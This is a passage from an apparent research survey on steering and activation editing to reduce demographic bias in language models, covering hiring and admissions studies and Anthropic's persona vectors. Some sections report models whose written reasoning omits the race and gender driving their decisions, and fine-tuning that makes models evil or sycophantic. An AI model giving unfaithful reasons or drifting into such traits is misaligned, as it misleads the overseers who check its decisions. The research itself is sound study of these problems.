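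The paper's main claim is that the internal scores differ between groups even where the answers don't. Reading levels hardly changed with gender or race. The expertise scores varied more, but not in a consistent direction. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, whereas Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences in the two smaller models and often increased them in Gemma 2 9B.

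The evidence for hidden gender and race bias is weaker than this suggests. According to the caption, these results show no significant differences between gender and race groups. In the hiring task, this was true of both hiring rates and expertise scores. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. Some differences appeared within particular professions, which an overall average could hide.

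Income is the clearest case because it affected the models' answers, which tended to be simpler for users who said they had a low income. This gap appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions but not in the base models, so the later training seems to have introduced it.

Fuentes and Mueller argue that a hidden difference matters because further training or an unusual prompt could make it affect the model's answers. The steering results show that the direction can affect answers, but the edits were very large. In the test of reading levels, the edit added five times the full difference between the average expert and novice sentences. A much smaller difference between two groups of users may have no effect.

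### Gains on bias benchmarks

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built eight steering vectors for Mistral 7B, one each for biases about age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and social class. Each vector is the top principal component of the activation differences within 300 pairs of BBQ questions. The two questions in a pair differ only in the letter of the answer, and the less stereotypical answer is the positive one. They chose the layer and strength for each vector using further BBQ questions.

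They then tested the vectors on new BBQ questions and on StereoSet, which measures whether a model finds stereotypical sentences more likely than anti-stereotypical ones. The StereoSet score also rises with general language ability and ranges from 0 to an ideal of 100. The BBQ and MMLU figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No edit | Prompt asking for fairness | Fine-tuned | Steered |
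|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, gender | 53.0 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 67.0 |
| BBQ, religion | 51.2 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 58.0 |
| BBQ, average of eight | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| StereoSet, gender | 58.2 | 54.8 | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| StereoSet, race | 65.9 | 65.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| StereoSet, religion | 87.6 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 83.5 |
| StereoSet, average of three | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

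Steering produced average gains of 12.8 points on BBQ and 1 point on StereoSet, and a gain of 8.3 points on a third test that uses prompts designed to provoke biased answers. According to the abstract, steering beat prompting in all cases, but prompting did better by almost 8 points on BBQ's religion questions. The StereoSet average combines gains for gender and race with a loss for religion. It leaves out StereoSet's questions about professions, which are the closest match to the occupational stereotypes in this section.

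The results on the two tests may differ partly because steering makes the model more likely to decline to answer. The paper's example of successful steering is a change from a person's name to "Can't answer". "Unknown" is the correct answer to half of the questions in BBQ, but StereoSet has no such option.

Steering also did the least damage to general knowledge, lowering MMLU by 3.9 points. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the fine-tuned model scored only 27.3%, little better than guessing between four options. That run is probably not a good example of fine-tuning.

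Multiple-choice tests can't show whether steered text is free of the stereotype. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, steered Gemma 3 4B to answer sexist statements with inclusive ones. Given "Boys are careless", the model wrote that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility", which removed the gender but applied the insult to everyone. They found this kind of failure in 5 of 47 outputs. In 25 others, the reply strayed too far from the original sentence, for instance by replacing "science" with "STEM fields". The model also had strict instructions in its prompt, so the steering vector may not have caused all of these faults.

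### When the average gap hides the bias

Some measures can improve while the bias gets worse. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, showed vision-language models pictures of a man and a woman in the same occupation and asked, for example, "Who is the doctor?" An unbiased model would choose each person half of the time. For an occupation o, let

Δ(o) = P(answer fits the stereotype) − P(answer goes against it)

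There are two ways to combine the values for different occupations. The **stereotype gap** is their average, weighted by how often each occupation appears. The **per-occupation bias** ignores the signs before averaging over the n occupations:

bias = (1/n) Σ |Δ(o)|

An invented example with two equally common occupations shows how they can diverge. The stereotype is that doctors are men and nurses are women.

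| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: model chooses the man | 60% | 70% |
| Δ for doctors | +20 | +40 |
| Nurse: model chooses the man | 40% | 65% |
| Δ for nurses | +20 | −30 |
| Stereotype gap | 20 | 5 |
| Per-occupation bias | 20 | 35 |

After steering, the model prefers men for both jobs. Choosing male doctors fits the stereotype and choosing male nurses goes against it, so the two preferences nearly cancel in the average. The gap therefore falls from 20 to 5 points, an apparent improvement, even though the person's gender now affects the choice more in both occupations. The biography experiments avoided this problem by squaring each profession's gap before averaging.

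Monteiro Paes and colleagues found this pattern when they applied contrastive activation addition, the method tested on Llama 2, to real models. They built the steering vectors from stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples and chose the strength that gave the lowest per-occupation bias without breaking the model.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Per-occupation bias before | Per-occupation bias after |
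|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 | 8.2 | 26.5 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.6 | 17.3 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7 | 15.9 | 32.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.0 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.9 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 37.2 |

In both Gemma models, the gap shrank while the per-occupation bias grew. The standard errors for the bias are between 1.6 and 2.1 points, so the increase in the smaller Gemma model could be due to chance, and the increase in the larger one is not much bigger than the uncertainty. Llama's bias clearly rose, but its gap rose too, so either measure would have revealed the problem. Steering also lowered the larger Gemma model's score on MMMU, a test of knowledge that uses images, by about 10 points.

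Their alternative, Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), learns the edit by trial and error instead of computing it from averages. For each occupation, it checks whether the model's answers mostly follow or contradict the stereotype. It then rewards answers of the less common kind, which pushes the answers for each occupation towards an even split. Other terms in the training objective limit how many neurons the edit changes and how far the model's outputs drift from the original. In Gemma 3 12B, DSO lowered the per-occupation bias from 26.5 to 15.0 points, and the model remained just as accurate at picking out the right person when the two people had different occupations. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the bias fell further, from 25.8 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on that task fell from 96.5% to 80.0%.

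Ordinary steering did better on text-only models, which had to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. Contrastive activation addition lowered the per-occupation bias in all three models tested, from 60.4 to 34.1 points in Qwen2.5 3B and by 3 to 7 points in the other two. The stereotype gap fell by similar amounts. The two measures were almost equal in these models from the start, because nearly all occupations leaned towards the stereotype and few leaned the other way to cancel them out.

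DSO greatly reduced the bias in Qwen2.5 3B, to 5.9 points, but partly by making the model decline to answer questions it could have answered. On questions with a clear answer, the share of "don't know" responses rose from 13.6% to 45.6%. The reported accuracy of 99.7% evidently excludes these responses.

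## Race and gender directions in admissions and hiring decisions

When a model screens applicants, researchers can change only the name on an application and check whether the decision changes. Two 2025 studies used this test and then edited the models' activations to make the decisions fairer. Nguyen and Tan's edit, described in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), worked on the prompts used to find it but often failed on others. Karvonen and Marks derived their edit from simple synthetic prompts, and it reduced bias in every realistic hiring scenario they tried.

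### Four applicants with the same qualifications

Nguyen and Tan tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applicants. The models answered yes or no to whether one of 20 American universities should admit an applicant, or whether an applicant should be hired for one of 40 jobs. Each admissions profile listed a first name, a grade average, the number of campus clubs and the number of strong recommendation letters. Each hiring profile listed a name, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The profiles didn't state race, but the names strongly suggested that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

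To measure bias, the researchers gave the model the same qualifications qᵢ with a name from each group r and recorded each decision D as 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The bias score is the average standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100:

bias score = (100/N) Σ σ{D(qᵢ, Asian), D(qᵢ, Black), D(qᵢ, Latino), D(qᵢ, White)}

A profile adds 0 to the average if all four applicants get the same decision, 43.3 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, so the four applicants received different decisions for between 27% and 31% of the profiles. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, since two White names could also lead to different answers. The systematic part is visible in the acceptance rates, which were 62% for White applicants, 58% for Asian, 52% for Latino and 50% for Black applicants.

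Instructions in the prompt did not fix this. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its bias score in admissions to 19.60 and lowered its acceptance rate by 25 points. An instruction rejecting affirmative action brought the score to 0 because Gemma then turned everyone down. Most of the instructions made Llama accept nearly everyone. A low bias score is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rate, since it can result from giving almost every applicant the same decision.

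### Finding race by swapping activations

The researchers located race with distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a subspace that behaves like a chosen variable. The method uses interchange interventions, which copy activations from one input to another, as in the study of pronoun choice.

Suppose the target applicant is Scott, who has good grades, and the source applicant is Deandre, who has poor ones. If a subspace R contains only race, copying that part of Deandre's activation into Scott's run should make the model treat Scott's qualifications as those of a Black applicant. With H(t) for the target's activation and H(s) for the source's, the edited activation is

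H′(t) = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

P keeps only the part of a vector inside R, and P⊥ keeps only the part outside it. If R were the first coordinate of a two-dimensional space, a target of (3, 2) and a source of (−1, 5) would give (−1, 2).

The correct answer after the swap is the unedited model's decision on an applicant with Scott's qualifications and Deandre's name. Training adjusts R until the edited runs match these answers as closely as possible. Because the two applicants have different qualifications, R cannot just store the source's decision. In one training example, the source is a weak applicant named Mei, yet the correct answer changes from no to yes because Gemma would have accepted an applicant named Mei with the target's qualifications.

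The swap worked best at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Using a subspace of 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, it gave the correct answer in 85% of admissions cases at layer 10 and 84% of hiring cases at layer 12. For Llama, it gave the correct answer in at most about 72% of cases, using 1,000 of 3,072 dimensions. Random guessing would be correct about half the time.

The training changes names rather than race itself, so the subspace may also contain other things that names suggest, such as gender or social class, if they affect the decision.

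### Averaging race within the subspace

To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over applicants of all four groups. They compared this with removing the component, removing a random 500-dimensional subspace, and averaging the whole activation. The table gives Gemma's bias score, with the change in its overall acceptance rate in brackets.

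| Edit | Admissions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.75 (+5 points) | 5.31 (+2) |
| Race subspace removed | 2.60 (+8) | 0.00 (−64) |
| Random subspace removed | 0.00 (−55) | 0.00 (−64) |
| Whole activation averaged | 11.94 (−1) | 29.30 (−24) |

The three scores of 0 come from rejecting every applicant. Averaging the race subspace was the only edit that reduced bias in both tasks and left the model usable. It slightly overcorrected in admissions, where Black applicants now had the highest acceptance rate (63%) and White applicants the lowest (58%).

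Averaging the whole activation across applicants barely reduced the admissions bias, although it made the last token's vector the same for every applicant in the average. Later layers can still get the name from earlier tokens, which is probably why an edit at one layer and one token does not stop the model from reintroducing race.

The method worked less well in Llama. In admissions, averaging lowered the score from 14.20 to 9.58, but White applicants went from the lowest acceptance rate to the highest. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%, while the rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%.

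### Other tasks and prompts

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether the subspace from Gemma's admissions prompts also worked on hiring decisions, on admissions profiles written as bulleted lists, and on profiles that stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name.

| Test | No edit | Race subspace averaged | Random subspace removed | Whole activation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4) | 3.95 (+6) | 20.67 (−38) |
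| Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37) | 6.52 (+23) | 15.19 (−8) |
| Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+21) | 23.03 (−5) | 5.05 (+16) |

In hiring, removing the admissions subspace produced a fall from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing a random subspace achieved more than two-thirds of that reduction. Both edits also narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates from 9.75 points to 1.75. These results weaken the evidence that the admissions subspace captures race in hiring.

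With the bulleted list, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%, so the lower bias score has no practical use. The prompt's wording changed along with its format, though the researchers describe only a seemingly innocuous change of format. The original prompt told Gemma to be "very selective" and stated an acceptance rate of 1%, while the list prompt told it to "consider carefully" and stated 20%. The subspace may have failed because of the new instructions as well as the bullets.

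When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did hardly any better than averaging the whole activation. The edit also raised the acceptance rate by 21 points.

How poorly a subspace transferred between two settings depended on which one it was found in. A subspace found with bulleted lists reduced bias in the original format from 10.94 to 6.44 and raised acceptance by only 2 points. One found with stated race reduced the bias caused by names from 12.04 to 4.41, but raised acceptance by 12 points. The researchers had no explanation for this asymmetry. In Llama, none of the transfer tests produced a useful reduction. For example, applying the admissions subspace to hiring made the model accept everyone.

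### Realistic details in hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks studied larger and newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the Black and White versions of the same résumés, or between the female and male versions.

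Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction against discrimination removes such differences. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short prompts, using four different instructions. They then added details a real employer might include: the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

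These details brought bias back, even though the anti-bias instructions remained in the prompt. The gaps reached 12 percentage points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described a job at Meta. With the same description, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to explain their reasoning first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

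The prompts were still simpler than a real hiring process. A reader of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, objected that the prompts contained almost no information about the job. The researchers replied that the candidates' skills varied so much that most would have been a poor match for any detailed job description.

### An affine edit at every layer

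For the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed one direction for race and one for gender from a synthetic dataset. The dataset, which a language model helped to write, has 116 templates for decisions about matters such as jobs and credit. They used it rather than the résumés partly because Nguyen and Tan had found poor transfer, and they wanted to test whether their own edit had the same problem.

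At each layer, the edit has four steps:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group, such as prompts with White and Black applicants, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Divide each coordinate of r₊ − r₋ by that coordinate's standard deviation σ, then scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Compute the midpoint between the two groups' projections, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model runs, move every token's projection to the midpoint for both race and gender:

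v′ = v − (v · u_race − b_race)u_race − (v · u_gender − b_gender)u_gender

The last step applies affine editing twice, once for each direction. If the two directions are not at right angles, each correction slightly disturbs the other, and the projections end up slightly off their midpoints.

Dividing by σ reduces the influence of coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the group averages differ by (2, 8) and the standard deviations are 1 and 8. Dividing gives (2, 1), so the direction depends mostly on the first coordinate, where the difference is large compared with the usual variation. But the edit no longer makes the group averages equal. It leaves a difference of (−2.8, 5.6), which a linear classifier could still use. LEACE would remove that difference, but an edit can change a model's decisions without erasing everything a classifier could use.

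The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It worked with different companies and with the demand for the top 10%, even though none of these details appeared in the data used to find the directions.

The edit also worked when race was only implied. The researchers removed the names and instead listed the candidate as an active member of the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of this advantage. Colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, but a race direction computed from unrelated prompts reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

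### The cost of the edit

The table shows how the edit affected general knowledge, measured by MMLU, and the overall interview rate with realistic prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
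| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The drop in MMLU score ranged from 0.1 points in Mistral to 3.7 in the smaller Gemma 3 model. Setting the race and gender components to zero broke the Gemma 3 models, although it had worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 in early tests. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the unusually large activations in the Gemma 3 models may explain the difference. Dividing by σ reduced the drop in MMLU score in these models.

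The researchers attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this probably can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B. Bringing one group up to another group's rate raises the average by half the gap between them. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the largest gap for any model when averaged over the four instructions, correcting both upwards would add only 12 points. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient as well as fairer. In short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

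Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with fine-tuning. In the LessWrong discussion, they said that fine-tuning on the synthetic dataset might not help, because the models were already unbiased on it.

### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender in tests where the decisions were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any, which is a reason to examine the models' activations.

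They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race and gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. One résumé described about 20 years of technical work for the military and government. The model called these skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but cited the same background as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker.

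Later work found that some models do mention such factors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumés, using a language model to suggest possible biases and create the altered versions. They counted a bias as unstated if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. By this standard, five models had unstated biases in favour of women and five in favour of Black candidates, with gaps of about 3–5 points.

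Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention can also be misleading, since Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Written reasons can reveal a possible bias, but a decision may still be unfair even if they don't mention demographics.

### The two studies found opposite biases

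Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma 2B favoured White applicants over Black ones, whereas every bias that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. Nguyen and Tan did not report gender bias.

The age and size of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2B's bias reversed when the prompt stated the applicant's race. It then accepted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black, 68% of Asian and 71% of Latino applicants. Later training may have taught the model to respond differently to explicit racial labels than to names.

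The wording of the job advert may also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to penalise the same candidates. Karvonen and Marks tested a similar idea by deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture. The advantage for Black and female candidates stayed about the same, so those passages did not cause it.

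The advantage for women extends beyond American employers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that assessed Japanese résumés, even when the prompt told them to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

However, the result depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was 1–2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female ones. The versions also described the candidates differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

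These reversals are a reason to move every applicant to the same midpoint value rather than add a vector, which would require a developer to know in advance which group the model favours in each task. Editing to a midpoint avoids this requirement as long as the direction and midpoint remain correct.

### Race information behind fair decisions

Karvonen and Marks derived useful race and gender directions from synthetic prompts on which the models' decisions were unbiased, so the models represented race and gender even though neither affected their answers.

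In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. The approval rates and the model's confidence did not differ by race. But the mean difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers until just before the last one.

They then multiplied this mean-difference vector by between 5 and 40 and added it to individual applications. At sensitive layers, this reversed almost all decisions in one direction. Moving White applicants towards the Black average had a much stronger effect than moving Black applicants towards the White average. In Qwen2.5 14B, the opposite was true.

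These edits show that later parts of the model can respond to the information. Because the edits were at least five times the average difference between the groups, they don't show that an ordinary name affects the decision. The researchers also made the model biased in two other ways, by having another language model adjust the prompt and by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer.

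Karvonen and Marks tried to predict such problems by looking for sparse autoencoder features related to race or gender that affected the answers to short prompts. Models with more of these features seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. The researchers had too few models to draw a firm conclusion, and the method did not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

### Why one edit may have transferred better

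The two editing studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Models edited | 2–3 billion parameters | 12–27 billion parameters |
| Data used to find the edit | One prompt format per task | 116 varied templates |
| How they found it | Trained to change the decision | Difference between group averages |
| Size | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
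| Where they applied it | Last token, one layer | Every token, every layer |
| Replacement value | Average over applicants | Midpoint from the synthetic data |

No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so the following explanations are hypotheses:

- **The training target may have tied the subspace to its prompt.** Distributed alignment search looks for whatever changes the answer to a particular question. This may include details of how the model reaches a decision in that format. A mean difference doesn't depend on the decision at all.
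- **Varied data may give a more general direction.** Averaging over many kinds of decisions should cancel features that are specific to one prompt.
- **A larger subspace may contain more unrelated information.** Averaging 500 dimensions could blur the applicants' qualifications as well as their race. The fact that removing 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone in two tests shows how disruptive an edit of this size can be.
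- **Editing every token and layer leaves fewer ways around the edit.** If an edit changes only the last token at one layer, later layers can read the name again.
- **Larger models may represent race more consistently.** The subspace worked less well in Llama, where the swaps were also less accurate, so a clear representation may be necessary for transfer.

The replacement value is a less likely explanation. Nguyen and Tan used an average over the applicants being judged, which can adapt to a new prompt, unlike a fixed midpoint, so this difference should have favoured them.

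A model may also use race differently in different tasks. Shan and Mueller found that the features behind stereotypes in Gemma 2 9B depended on the task. Switching off features that influenced its answers about education even increased bias overall. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit in a wider range of contexts, but the decision was always whether to interview someone.

The two measures of bias can give different results for the same decisions. Suppose that, among 100 applicants, changing a White-associated name to a Black-associated one turns ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections. The interview rates remain equal, so Karvonen and Marks's measure would be 0. Nguyen and Tan's bias score, applied to the two groups, would be 10, because it counts all 20 changes. Gaps below 2.5 points therefore don't guarantee that individual applicants would receive the same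 decision under another name.

### How alignment training changes the picture

The newer biases may come partly from alignment training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications, whose résumés stated their race, gender and disability status.

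After accounting for qualifications, models with alignment training chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In experiments with human employers, women received 4% more positive responses, while Black applicants received 32% fewer and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

The researchers compared ten models before and after alignment training to see what the training changed. They estimated how much each characteristic changed the log odds of being chosen. The last two columns give these effects as equivalent months of work experience, calculated by dividing each effect by that of an extra year's experience and converting the result to months.

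| Candidate | Effect before | Effect after | In months of experience, before | In months of experience, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that alignment training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates by 396% and 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These effects grew mostly because the models' choices were close to random before this training and less random after it. The effects of education, experience and other qualifications also rose, by 235–352%. Relative to the effect of a year's experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the penalty for disability shrank.

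To see how this happens inside a model, the researchers changed one characteristic of the first candidate, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how the last token's activation moved. They projected the change onto the direction that separates the answers "1" and "2":

effect = average of (h_changed − h_original) · (w₁ − w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the vectors the model uses to score the two answers. A positive effect moves the activation towards choosing the first candidate. The shift is the effect after alignment training minus the effect before it.

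| Change to the first candidate | Shift at the final layer | Average shift over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| White to Black | +0.440 | +0.184 |
| Male to female | +0.267 | +0.094 |
| Non-disabled to disabled | −0.083 | +0.049 |

These figures are for Olmo 3 32B. The shifts were near zero in the early layers. In later layers, the race and gender shifts became positive, while the disability shift became negative. Disability also had the lowest average shift in the two other models tested, although its average in Olmo 3 32B was still slightly positive.

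At the final layer, the projection is almost the same as the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, so it largely duplicates the information in the model's choices and is not independent evidence about the cause of the bias. The earlier layers are more informative, but the direction there represents the choice between two candidates rather than disability itself.

Wang and colleagues connect the difference to Olmo 3's training data. In its safety examples, content about how a group is perceived or treated was 22% less common for disability than for gender, and 33% less common than for race. They did not test this explanation by training a model on more balanced data. Neither study shows whether a similar edit would remove the disability penalty, because Wang and colleagues made no edits and Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender.

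## Using character-trait directions to find faulty training data

The edits in the previous sections change a model after training has given it a bias. A direction can also help earlier, by identifying training examples that would cause a problem, so that developers can correct the data instead of editing the activations. This use requires the direction to pick out the right examples, but not to control the model's behaviour.

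In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues computed directions for character traits such as sycophancy. They used these directions to track a model's behaviour, predict the effects of fine-tuning and flag the training examples responsible. They also compared two ways to limit a trait. Steering against it after training reduced the trait but lowered the model's general ability, while steering towards it during training avoided most of that loss.

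### From a description to a vector

A persona vector is a mean-difference vector for a character trait. Once researchers supply the trait's name and a short description, the process is automated. Software writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, then has the model answer the same questions under both. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) average the residual-stream activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer before computing the mean difference.

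Contrastive activation addition, the method tested on Llama 2, used pairs of prompts that differed in a single letter. Persona vectors come from whole written answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, but the two groups of answers being compared can differ systematically in length, tone or vocabulary as well as in the trait.

Chen and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on three traits, "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, and ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. To check the vectors for the three main traits, they added each one while the model generated text. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it make things up.

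Which model writes the contrasting prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait vectors for LLaMA-3-8B remained effective when small open models wrote these prompts.

### Watching a trait before the answer appears

To test the vectors as monitors, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and paired them with different questions. They measured the projection of the model's activations onto the trait's direction before the model began to answer. The projection was higher when the answer showed the trait, so it could be used to predict the trait before there was any text to check.

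This test is fairly easy because some of the prompts openly asked for the behaviour, so a vector could do well by detecting the instruction. A developer would also want to catch changes that nobody asked for, such as a chatbot becoming more flattering as a conversation goes on.

A single direction may also be too few for some traits. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes detectors for sycophancy and deception in two small Llama models. The sycophancy data sets fell into two clusters, and detectors transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, so a detector built from one kind of sycophancy could miss the other. The deception data sets did not split this way. In this study, persona vectors were still a good starting point for detectors that have to work in several contexts.

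Tracking a trait during training also requires its direction to keep the same meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. It follows the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous through successive saved versions of models, and finds that the vectors remain informative across those versions and through the later stages of training.

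### Predicting the effect of a data set

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways that are hard to foresee from the data. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Chen and colleagues built data sets that cause such changes. One contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and a model trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The answers themselves were neither evil nor sycophantic, so someone checking them for those traits would probably have kept them.

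The researchers estimated the effect of each training example with its projection difference, which is the projection of the training answer onto the trait's direction minus the projection of the model's own answer to the same prompt. The subtraction matters because training mostly teaches a model what it does not already do. For example, suppose one training answer has a projection of 5 and the model's own answer has 4.5, while another training answer has a projection of 3 and the model's own answer has −1. The first training answer has the higher projection, but the second would push the model much further toward the trait because its projection difference is 4 rather than 0.5.

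Averaging the estimate over a data set requires no training run. Anthropic reports that this average predicted well which of the constructed data sets would induce which traits.

### Flagging single examples

Because the constructed data sets were designed to cause problems, the researchers ran a harder test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each trait, they fine-tuned separate models on the examples with the highest projection differences, the examples with the lowest, and a random selection. Models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on random examples, and models trained on the low group typically showed less.

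The researchers changed the training data and observed a change in behaviour, so the examples identified with the direction do produce the trait. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between projections and a judge's ratings of the text.

The researchers then used a language model to filter out every example that openly showed the trait, and repeated the comparison on the rest. The pattern held, so the direction had detected something that the filter missed. Some requests for romantic or sexual role-play had high values for sycophancy. The examples flagged for hallucination included answers to vague requests, perhaps because such answers have to fill in details that the user never gave.

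A developer still has to decide whether such examples are faulty. A company might want its chatbot to answer vague requests, and would then have to weigh that against a rise in invented facts. The experiment also compared extreme groups, whereas a developer would more often remove a few flagged examples from a large data set and train on the rest. The benefit of that could be much smaller than the difference between the high and low groups.

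### Steering after training and during it

When a data set is known to cause a trait but is too useful to discard, the trait's vector can also be used to edit the model. Chen and colleagues first tried ordinary steering. They fine-tuned the model on the data, then subtracted the vector whenever the model generated text. This reversed much of the change in character, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell.

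The second edit, **preventative steering**, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning but not afterwards. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Models trained this way largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU.

This happens because fine-tuning changes a model's weights only as much as it must to fit the data. If the edit already supplies the sycophantic part of an answer, the weights don't have to change to produce it. Suppose a model starts with a projection of 0 on the trait direction, and a projection of 4 best fits the training answers. If the researchers add α during training, the change in weights only has to supply the remaining 4 − α.

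| Edit | Projection the weights have learned | Projection when people use the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Subtract 4 after training | 4 | 0 |
| Add 2 during training | 2 | 2 |
| Add 4 during training | 0 | 0 |

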